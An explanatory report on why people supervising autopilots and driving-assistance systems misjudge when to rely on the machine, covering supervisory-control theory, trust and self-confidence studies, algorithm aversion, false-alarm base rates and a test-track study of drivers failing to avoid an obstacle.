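# Why autopilot users misjudge when they would do better than the machine

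## What an autopilot leaves for the person to do

Automation is any device or system that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. An autopilot is automation that steers or controls a vehicle while a person remains responsible for it. (Autopilot with a capital A is a Tesla product.) That person no longer works the controls continuously, but sets the system's targets, watches what it does and overrides it when necessary. Engineers call this role supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who wrote much of the theory, dates it to the late 1950s, according to the summary in *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*. At that time, computers began to take over tasks such as keeping the liquid in a tank at a set level, and the people who had done this work began to monitor it instead.

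People supervising an autopilot repeatedly have to judge whether they or the machine would handle the next moment better. They often judge wrongly, and either leave control with a machine that is about to fail or take it from one that would have done better.

This report uses two kinds of autopilot as examples. On an airliner, the pilots enter a heading, an altitude or a whole route, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow it. A companion system, the autothrottle, adjusts engine power to hold a speed. In a partly automated car, the system keeps the car in its lane and holds a set speed, slowing for the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road.

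### Stages and levels

A machine can take over different parts of a task. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman with Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, sets out a widely used scheme that divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the car, cameras and radar detect the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. Software works out how fast the gap is closing, decides to brake, and applies the brakes.

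Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For decisions, the three researchers used a ten-step scale. At step one, the computer offers no help. At step five, it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at step six, it acts unless the person vetoes it in time. At step ten, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

An autopilot holding an altitude automates the action but hardly any of the decision, since the pilot chose the altitude. An airliner's collision-avoidance system usually automates much of the decision and leaves the action to the pilot. It finds nearby aircraft, predicts a conflict and advises a climb or a descent, which the pilot then flies or declines to fly. In 2002 a crew over Überlingen, Germany, followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of that advice, and two aircraft collided. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction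 Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) includes the collision among 37 cases collected for the US Department of Transportation. The four stages are more useful for describing tasks than for predicting behaviour, and Jamieson and Skraaning caution that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex real systems.

Cars have a simpler scale, set out in the engineering body SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels of driving automation: none (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full (5). In SAE's summary chart (2021), a Level 1 feature supports either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature supports both together. At Level 3, the person must drive when the feature requests it. Levels 4 and 5 never require a takeover, but a Level 4 feature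 works only in limited conditions. Engineers call the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as road type, speed and weather, its operational design domain.

The clearest division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to the copy of the chart in PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the person in the driver's seat is driving at every level up to Level 2, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly. A Level 2 system may fail to detect an object, or detect it and respond badly, and still fit the definition, because noticing hazards and responding to them remains the driver's job. The level describes the driver's intended role, not their actual behavior. By SAE's reasoning, someone who stops watching the road is still the driver but is neglecting that role.

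*Level of Driving Automation* reproduces SAE's list of duties for Level 1 drivers, which Level 2 drivers share. These duties include supervising the system, intervening to keep the vehicle safe, taking over the whole driving task immediately when required, and deciding when it is appropriate to engage or disengage the system. Formally, then, the driver is always responsible for judging whether they or the system should drive. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman argues that the safety of such cars depends on whether the supervisor can intervene effectively, and that this is harder than it sounds. He adds that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between a supervised system and a driverless one, and that drivers who miss the difference may not see why they must keep paying attention.

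### Bainbridge's ironies

Well before such cars existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising is hard. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the cockpit.

Bainbridge starts with designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. A designer who automates everything possible also still leaves the operator with the tasks that were too difficult to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", since nobody chose them because people do them well. The operator usually has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

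Taking over requires manual skill. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly from one level to another with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. If the process starts to swing after a takeover, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control. People mostly take over when something has gone wrong, so they are likely to need unusual actions, which take more skill than normal running.

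It also requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge of how the process behaves comes from practice with feedback, and people retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Knowledge of what the process is doing right now takes time to build. Operators of manual plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

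The person's remaining job is to watch the machine, which is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, and concluded that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

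A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She also found it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

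Bainbridge based her argument on a few earlier studies and a good deal of reasoning, so her paper is best read as a set of predictions. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch reviewed later accidents, some of them in aviation, and concluded that the problems she raised remained unsolved.

Part of Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to cars than to the industrial plants she was writing about. She accepted manual shutdown where a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she held that the process should not exist. A driver on a motorway may have only seconds to respond, but at Level 2 the driver is still the fallback.

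### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named four things people do with automation. Use is voluntarily switching it on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise and disconnects it to land by hand. Misuse is relying too much on automation when the person would do better by taking over or checking it more closely. Disuse is leaving automation off when it would do better than the person. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance.

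Misuse of the autopilot nearly led to disaster on a China Airlines Boeing 747 in February 1985, in a case that Sheridan and Nadler retell. Late in a tiring flight from Taipei, the aircraft lost its rightmost engine and began to roll to the right. The autopilot countered by rolling left. The pilot, hands off the controls while looking for the cause, missed the few signs of how much the autopilot was correcting: a control wheel turned to the left, a sideslip and a falling speed. No instrument showed that the autopilot had reached its limit. The nose went down and the right wing dropped before the pilot switched to manual control, recovered at 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. The pilot had been trained to take manual control in such an event but had forgotten to do so; fatigue, boredom and the lack of indications also contributed. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants,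 where automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes disuse in paper mills, where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Parasuraman and Riley found that alarms that go off when nothing is wrong are a common cause of disuse. For both an alarm and a person keeping watch, a hit is a report of a real problem, a miss is a real problem that goes unreported, and a false alarm is a report when there is no problem. A designer who sets an alarm to respond to the slightest sign of a problem will get few misses but many false alarms.

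The share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, meaning how often the problem occurs. Suppose that 1 landing approach in 10,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm sounds on 99 per cent of the dangerous approaches and 1 per cent of the safe ones. Of a million approaches, 100 are dangerous. The alarm sounds on 99 of those and on 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector is good. Crews who learn this from experience have some reason to ignore the alarm, but if they do, they will ignore the real warnings too.

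The Washington subway is the example of abuse. In November 1995 its management ended routine manual driving. A computer system controlled acceleration, speed and braking, the train operators mostly monitored, and controllers could allow manual driving only in emergencies. On the evening of 6 January 1996 snow began to fall and trains started to overrun station platforms. One controller told investigators that he had asked several times between 10:00 and 10:30 p.m. for permission to let operators drive manually, and that his superintendent had refused each time, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). At about 10:40 a train slid past the platform at Shady Grove, Maryland, continued for about 470 feet and hit a standing train. The operator of the moving train died.

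The brakes had worked as specified. But according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), the control system was designed for trains that could always slow by at least 1.65 miles per hour each second, and the cars' specification guaranteed only 0.88 on slippery rails. The board blamed management for making automatic operation standard in all weather before it understood such mismatches, and for not letting staff use their own knowledge and judgement.

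Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. The subway case suggests how it can lead to misuse. The NTSB warned that operators without regular practice would not maintain their proficiency or self-confidence in manual driving, and such operators have good reason to rely on the machine even when it is performing badly. The refusals that night were different, because the operators had no choice. Disuse can follow when an alarm's designer considers only misses, and it may also follow from the job itself. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She connected this with the importance of skill to workers' confidence and their standing among others.

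### Trust and reliance

Misuse and disuse are behaviours, which are an imperfect guide to what people think of a machine. Lee and See use the word trust for an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is letting the automation act, or acting on its output. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but circumstances affect whether people act on that intention. A pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Counting how often drivers switch a system on therefore measures reliance, while a questionnaire about the system measures something closer to trust.

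Trust can exceed what the system can do (overtrust) or fall short of it (distrust). It can also vary too little when the system's capability changes, which Lee and See call poor resolution. For example, a driver may trust a car about equally on a clear motorway and in roadworks, even though the car copes far worse with roadworks.

Even a driver whose trust matched the machine exactly would also have to consider the task and their own state, because the better choice between manual control and the autopilot changes with both. Bainbridge cites experiments by Ephrath and Young (1981) in which manual control gave better results on a single simple control task, while the autopilot gave better results in a busy cockpit simulator. She also quotes H. W. Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when the load was light, but overrode it much more often when the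 load was heavy. People may take back control just when the machine would help them most. The tasks differed, though, so these results do not prove that Sinaiko's operators chose badly.

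## How people compare their own ability with the machine's

The usual standard for judging choices like those of Sinaiko's operators is the expected result. People should rely on automation when it is likely to do better than they would in the same situation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines this standard in terms of gains and losses. It calls relying on automation too much misuse and relying on it too little disuse.

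The rule applies to the situation at hand, and averages can mislead. In an invented example, a machine and a person face the same 10,000 situations, 9,900 ordinary and 100 unusual. Their errors are as follows.

| Who is in control | Errors in 9,900 ordinary situations | Errors in 100 unusual situations | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Always the person | 99 | 5 | 104 |
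| Whichever is better in each kind of situation | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A user who knew only the totals would leave the machine on all the time, since it makes fewer than half as many errors. To bring the total down to 15, the user would also have to recognize the unusual situations and take over in them.

Nobody distinguishes unusual situations from ordinary ones perfectly, so it matters how accurate people need to be. In this example, taking over in an unusual situation prevents 0.35 errors on average, because the machine errs 40 per cent of the time and the person 5 per cent. Taking over in an ordinary situation adds about 0.009 errors. If the person takes over in a share *h* of the unusual situations and a share *f* of the ordinary ones, the expected total number of errors is 50 − 35*h* + 89*f*.

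A person who takes over in 80 per cent of the unusual situations and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones ends up with about 31 errors, well below the 50 that would occur if they never took over. This is true even though the machine was more likely to do better in 990 of the person's 1,070 takeovers. If the person instead takes over in 40 per cent of ordinary situations, the total rises to about 58, which is worse than never taking over.

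The sum also treats all errors as equally bad. If an error in an unusual situation does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the machine's errors do 410 units of harm and the person's do 149. The person is then the better choice if only one can be used throughout. Switching perfectly between the two would reduce the harm to 60 units. All of this assumes that the person is in practice and following events, but a supervisor may not be.

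### Recognition, appraisal and intent errors

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, trace wrong choices to three causes, including recognition errors and appraisal errors. In a recognition error, the person does not realise there is a choice. A pilot struggling to hold a heading by hand, for example, may not think of the autopilot. In an appraisal error, the person compares the options but misjudges how well one or both would do. A driver may mistake an unusual situation for an ordinary one, or overestimate their own skill.

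The remaining cause is knowingly choosing the worse option. For example, a driver may accept that the car would keep its lane better but steer anyway because they enjoy it. Beck and colleagues called this an action error, a term later changed to intent error.

An observer who sees only that the driver switched the system off cannot tell which error, if any, the driver made. The errors need different remedies, though. Accurate figures on how well the driver and the system each perform can correct an appraisal error, but a driver who already accepts those figures and would still rather drive gets no new reason from them to use the system.

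People can misjudge either the machine's ability or their own. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and rely on the aid accordingly. On this account, making a machine more reliable will not increase its use until people believe it is more reliable than they are. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to overrate their own performance, as they do in many other settings. For example, people underestimate how long their work will take and claim too much credit for what a group produces.

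### The soldier-detection experiments

Dzindolet and her co-workers tested these ideas by having students look for soldiers in about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, and the student had to say whether it contained a soldier. Around half did, with the soldier camouflaged to varying degrees. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide. The researchers described it as a computer routine that scanned the picture for contrasts suggesting a human being.

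In one experiment, students saw the aid's verdict before they answered, either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Students had unlimited time to decide. Their error rate was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right, and this pattern held at all three levels of reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that these students were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it.

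The two numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Anyone who gives good advice any weight will err more often when the advice is wrong, so the gap shows that the aid influenced the students, but not that it influenced them too much. We can roughly treat the two figures as plain error rates that held in every group, although the researchers derived them from a signal-detection measure. Students with the 90 per cent aid would then have erred on about 14 per cent of slides (0.9 × .13 + 0.1 × .27). Copying the aid every time would have reduced that to 10 per cent, so, judged by expected results, they relied on it too little. Students with the 60 per cent aid would have erred on about 19 per cent of slides, compared with 40 per cent if they had always copied it. Whether they would have done better with no aid depends on how well they saw the soldiers unaided.

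In a second group of studies, the students answered and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's decision. After the last slide, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues also describe related work by Moes and others, in which 67 per cent of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

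The order of events may explain why students leaned towards the aid in the first procedure and away from it in the second. When the aid's verdict comes first, students can rely on it instead of doing their own search, a habit known as automation bias. Having seen the slide for less than a second, they may have little evidence to weigh against the verdict. When students answer first, they already have a judgement to defend and may see a disagreement with the aid as the aid's mistake.

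Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies. The studies also measured different things. One recorded a long series of individual answers, and the others recorded a single all-or-nothing choice about pay. A person might well rely on advice for individual slides and still refuse to hand over the whole job. Drivers make both kinds of choice when they decide whether to switch a system on and then, from moment to moment, whether to go along with what it does.

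A low opinion of machines does not seem to explain the refusals. Before starting, students who expected help from the automated aid predicted that it would make about 14 errors in 200 slides, while those who expected help from a previous participant predicted about 46. Lee and See suggest that expecting near-perfection can itself lead people to stop relying on a machine once they discover that it makes mistakes.

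The students' written reasons suggest both appraisal and intent errors. In one experiment, 23 per cent said they trusted the aid less than themselves, which is a matter of appraisal. Others felt they ought to rely on themselves, a reason given by about 17 per cent of those with an automated aid and 44 per cent of those with a human one. One student thought it fairer to earn coupons on their own performance. A student who thinks that way may have judged the aid correctly and rejected it anyway.

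Among students whose aid had done about as well as they had, 71 per cent explained that choosing the aid would not have earned them more. That was true, but it was no reason to prefer their own decisions, as all of them had. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that relying on one's own decisions gives a comforting sense of control.

In an experiment from 2000 that Dzindolet and colleagues summarise, students disused the aid less when the researchers told them about its superior performance, whether after each slide, at the end, or both. Some of the disuse must therefore have come from appraisal errors, in which students misjudged their ability relative to the aid's. But the 81 per cent who kept their own decisions had also received feedback, so they either did not believe it or had other reasons for relying on themselves.

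Higher stakes might not help, because the framework predicts that people who care more about the outcome will put in more effort themselves and rely on the aid less, which will sometimes be the wrong choice. Dzindolet and colleagues cite interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. They had not yet tested the prediction by varying the stakes in an experiment.

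### Trust against self-confidence

Someone who runs a continuous process has to judge the machine while using it, and that judgment changes over time. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the automatic controllers against their confidence in their own manual skill.

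They tested this on a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. As Dzindolet and colleagues describe the set-up, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, and participants could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, switching as they pleased. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control. At the end of each session, participants rated how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were of doing the work by hand.

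Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments in which participants could run a plant by hand or use automatic controllers. They tended to use the controllers when their trust in them exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when their trust was lower. A statistical model that tracked trust and self-confidence over time, and allowed for each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control, accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the standing preferences matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Operators also checked controllers more often when they did not trust them.

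These figures measure how well the model describes operators' choices, not whether those choices were good. A person who overrates the machine and themselves by the same amount will still make the right comparison, while a person who judges the machine correctly but is overconfident will not. Trust and self-confidence also don't explain all of the fit, because the model includes the standing preferences too. Dzindolet and colleagues stress that participants differed greatly from one another and seldom switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure.

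Other studies in Lee and See's review show that self-confidence can mislead people by itself. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), the automation copied the participants' own earlier behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers who knew the city than among those who didn't. The drivers who knew the city were confident in their own knowledge of it, and some may have been right to prefer it to the aid.

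Trust also lags behind changes in the machine's performance. Lee and See report that a fault lowers trust most at once, and that the effect then fades exponentially, with a time constant that measures how quickly trust adjusts to a change in the machine. If the time constant were three trials, about 37 per cent of the effect would remain after three trials and about 14 per cent after six. This lag does little harm when a controller's quality changes slowly, but it is a serious handicap for a driver whose system works well on one stretch of road and badly on the next.

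Trust may not recover when a machine improves, because an operator who has switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller would perform. Lee and See offer this as one reason why trust in the pasteurisation plant did not return fully after reliability rose. The same effect can magnify small differences between people. Someone who starts out slightly more trusting uses the machine, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone slightly less trusting leaves it off and misses that evidence. Some operators deliberately accept worse performance for a while to find out how a controller behaves, which looks like a wrong choice at the time but may lead to better ones later.

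A small fault with unpredictable effects damages operators' trust more than a large but constant one, because they can learn to work around a constant error. This reaction is fairly sensible, since if a controller always overheats the juice by two degrees, the operator can set it two degrees lower.

Trust should match the machine's capability overall (calibration) and change along with it (resolution). It should also have what Lee and See call specificity, both functional and temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own record. A pilot might trust an autopilot to hold an altitude but doubt its handling of one kind of approach. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment as circumstances change.

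In the invented example, a person could know that the machine errs in 50 of 10,000 situations and still make all 35 avoidable errors. Their overall calibration would be perfect, but it would lack temporal specificity. Functional specificity seems easier to achieve, at least where the parts are clearly separate. In the pasteurisation studies, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

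### False alarms

When an alarm sounds, the crew have to weigh it against their own impression that nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule turns Parasuraman and Riley's point about base rates, in *Humans and Automation*, into a formula for the probability that a hazard is real once the alarm has sounded:

P(hazard, given an alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

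Suppose a hazard is present on 0.1 per cent of occasions, and the alarm sounds on 99 per cent of those and on 5 per cent of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is true is (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ [(0.99 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.999)], or about 0.019, so only about 2 alarms in 100 are true. A better hit rate hardly changes this, since even an alarm that never missed a hazard would be correct only about 2 per cent of the times it sounded. For half the alarms to be true, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

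Ignoring such an alarm is not necessarily a good policy, even though a crew that does so will be right 98 times in 100. The alarm raises the probability of a hazard about nineteenfold, and there are about 50 false alarms for each true one. If a response would avert the harm, responding is worthwhile whenever a missed hazard would do more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless response. A needless climb uses some fuel and time, while a collision can kill everyone on board, so ignoring a collision warning at these odds would be disuse. Ignoring a warning of a trivial fault might be right. When this alarm stays quiet, the chance of a hazard falls to about 1 in 95,000.

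People's responses to an alarm depend on what they believe about its record, and a false belief can sometimes improve those responses. In experiments by Bliss and others that Lee and See review, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

Designers cannot solve the problem by perfecting the alarm without considering how willing the person is to respond to it. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an analysis by Sorkin and Woods (1985), which found that the alarm threshold that gave the machine its best score alone did not give the machine and the person their best combined score.

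### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Forecasting experiments can test more directly whether people hold machines to a harsher standard, because researchers can score the person and the machine on the same cases. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such studies. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They received eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

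The researchers varied what people saw before they chose between themselves and the model. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants. Each forecast that came close enough earned a dollar. The model was the better choice for every group, and on average would have earned people $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

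People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, but seeing their own errors did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. The pattern recurred when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. People also showed it when choosing between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so wounded pride cannot fully explain it.

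Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model win, and they too were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. (In one of the smaller studies, the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers left out those who had seen the human win.)

Confidence ratings suggest why people chose the human over the model. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but seeing the human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Most people who said they were equally confident in the two chose the human, so people had to be clearly more confident in the model to choose it. Self-confidence also mattered. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual 5, those participants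 became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, though their confidence in the model did not change.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. Some people read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the number was the same. The researchers then calculated the weight on advice:

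weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and settles on 153, they have moved halfway towards that estimate and given it a weight of 50 per cent.

In the first experiment, 202 people estimated how heavy a person was from a photograph. The average weight they gave to advice was 45 per cent when they believed it came from an algorithm and 30 per cent when they believed it came from other people. For predictions about songs' positions in the charts, the figures were 37 and 21 per cent, and for predictions about whether one stranger would find another attractive, 38 and 26 per cent. When people in a later experiment could choose their adviser, 75 per cent preferred the algorithm to another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of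 the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the studies made different comparisons. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and their participants had not seen either adviser make mistakes. They note that participants in the aversion studies who had no experience of either forecaster also chose the model more often than the human. Seeing the model err drove people away from it. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Even the 45 per cent weight that participants gave the advice in the photograph experiment was too low, since the advice averaged hundreds of guesses and was off by only a pound.

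Experience can make people rely on automation more or less. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In a study by Riley that Lee and See discuss, pilots relied on automation more than students did. The forecasters' experience with the task may have raised their confidence in themselves, whereas the pilots were also used to working with automation.

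The aversion studies come closer to the situation of autopilot users, who compare the machine with themselves and can watch it work. These studies suggest that users will rely on an autopilot too little after seeing it make errors. But if it rarely makes visible errors, or its limits stay hidden, its users are much like the participants who had never seen the model fail, who tended to trust it. The studies also used forecasting, a slow task with no vehicle to control, and no participant had to notice a failure in time to correct it.

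### Advice from language models

Recent work on reliance has turned to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They describe the decision to rely on a model in familiar terms, as depending on how likely the user thinks the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and the stakes.

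Each estimate is harder to make than with a soldier detector. An answer can be partly right, and the same model may be good at one subject and poor at another. False statements are often worded as confidently as true ones, so users may take fluency for accuracy. A model's answers also tend to agree with the user's view, so when both are wrong, the user may take the agreement as confirmation.

Ibrahim and colleagues also examined 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. They used three language models to label the reports in which people had relied on an AI system without checking it adequately. The number of such reports per year rose between 2015 and 2025, as AI use spread. However, the database cannot show how often people know when to overrule AI advice, because it does not count the times when they rightly accepted the advice,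 or wrongly rejected it without anyone noticing.

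## How unclear limits and modes lead to overreliance

Users need to know where a machine's ability ends to overrule it at the right moments. In an experiment, the researcher can tell participants how often an automated aid is right, but an autopilot's limits depend on the road, the weather, the traffic and the settings, and they can change several times in one journey.

### The edge of the operational design domain

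A car's operational design domain might be divided motorways with clear lane markings, in dry weather, below 130 kilometres an hour. Software enforces some of these limits, for example by preventing the system from engaging above a set speed. Others appear only in the owner's manual, and drivers can still use the system outside them.

Even within its domain, a Level 2 system can miss an object on the kind of road it was designed for. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020) distinguish this kind of system limitation, which the manual often discloses, from a silent failure, in which the system stops working as intended without warning. The two can look identical to the driver, because in both cases the car continues towards the object.

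Drivers have trouble telling when the system is near its limit because they can feel the steering but not the quality of the information behind it. A camera that follows lane markings picks them up less clearly as the paint fades, the rain gets heavier or the sun drops low. The software may still find the markings, so the car holds its lane as smoothly as before. The driver therefore can't feel that the software is close to losing them, at which point the car drifts or hands back the steering.

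According to guidance from the US road-safety regulator, cited in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver. Yet only the Level 2 system requires the driver to watch the road constantly.

Drivers learn little about a system's limits from uneventful trips, which are weak evidence about rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 trip in 500 includes a situation the system cannot handle. After 200 trips, about 67 per cent of drivers will not have met one. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 200 trips without trouble rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 67. A record that feels like proof that the system works would therefore also fit a system that fails seven times as often.

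Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes that every trip tests the system. A driver can't learn how the car responds to a stopped vehicle from a commute with none in the lane. A driver who brakes early out of habit doesn't learn what the car would have done either. Yet each uneventful trip adds to the impression that the system's limit is further off than it is.

### A stationary vehicle ahead

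Many adaptive cruise control systems, which hold a set speed and slow for traffic ahead, have had trouble with vehicles standing still in the lane. Their radar measures how fast the distance to an object is changing, and everything fixed to the ground approaches at the car's own speed. A stopped lorry therefore resembles an overhead sign, a bridge or a metal plate in the road, especially if the radar cannot judge height well. A car that braked for all of these would constantly brake needlessly, so designers of many older systems chose to discount stationary objects, at least at higher speeds, accepting some misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Better radar and cameras have since reduced the problem, by an amount that depends on the model and its software.

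In a traffic jam, the system follows moving cars that then stop. This is easier than detecting a car that was already stopped, because the radar picks the car out from the background while it is still moving. But the driver just sees the car ahead stop and their own car stop behind it, and after a hundred repetitions naturally concludes that the system also brakes for cars that were already stopped.

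The difference matters when the car ahead swerves into another lane and uncovers a stopped vehicle, which engineers call a cut-out. The system has lost the car it was following and may treat the lane as clear. A driver who believes the system brakes for stopped cars has a reason to wait a moment for it to do so. If the stopped vehicle is 60 metres away, a car travelling at 70 kilometres an hour reaches it in about 3.1 seconds. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 27 metres, which leaves the driver roughly 1.7 seconds to start braking. A driver who waits two seconds for the system to act can no longer stop in time, though there may still be room to steer around the vehicle.

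For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues staged this situation on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 with special software that drove almost perfectly, following another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. After 30 minutes, the car ahead steered out of the lane, revealing either a car-shaped balloon or a full rubbish bag in the XC90's path.

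In the first of three experiments, the instructions described the vehicle as self-driving but asked people to supervise it. The car braked by itself, and only one of the 30 participants had begun to steer before it braked. In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the 76 drivers had to avoid the object themselves. Twenty-one of them (28 per cent) hit it, although they were looking at it.

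Ignorance of the rules does not explain the collisions. In the second experiment, 16 participants read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise, and 5 of them (31 per cent) hit the bag. The 60 people in the third experiment had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days before the drive. The training covered objects the car would not detect and included a video showing when to step in, and 16 people (27 per cent) crashed. The difference between the two rates is well within chance for groups of this size.

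An earlier fault did not make drivers wary either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not intervene. The collisions with the bag happened only 15 minutes later. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have recovered in that time, or that experience with one kind of problem does not carry over to another. The second explanation makes some sense, since drifting out of a lane is not direct evidence of whether the car can detect a bag.

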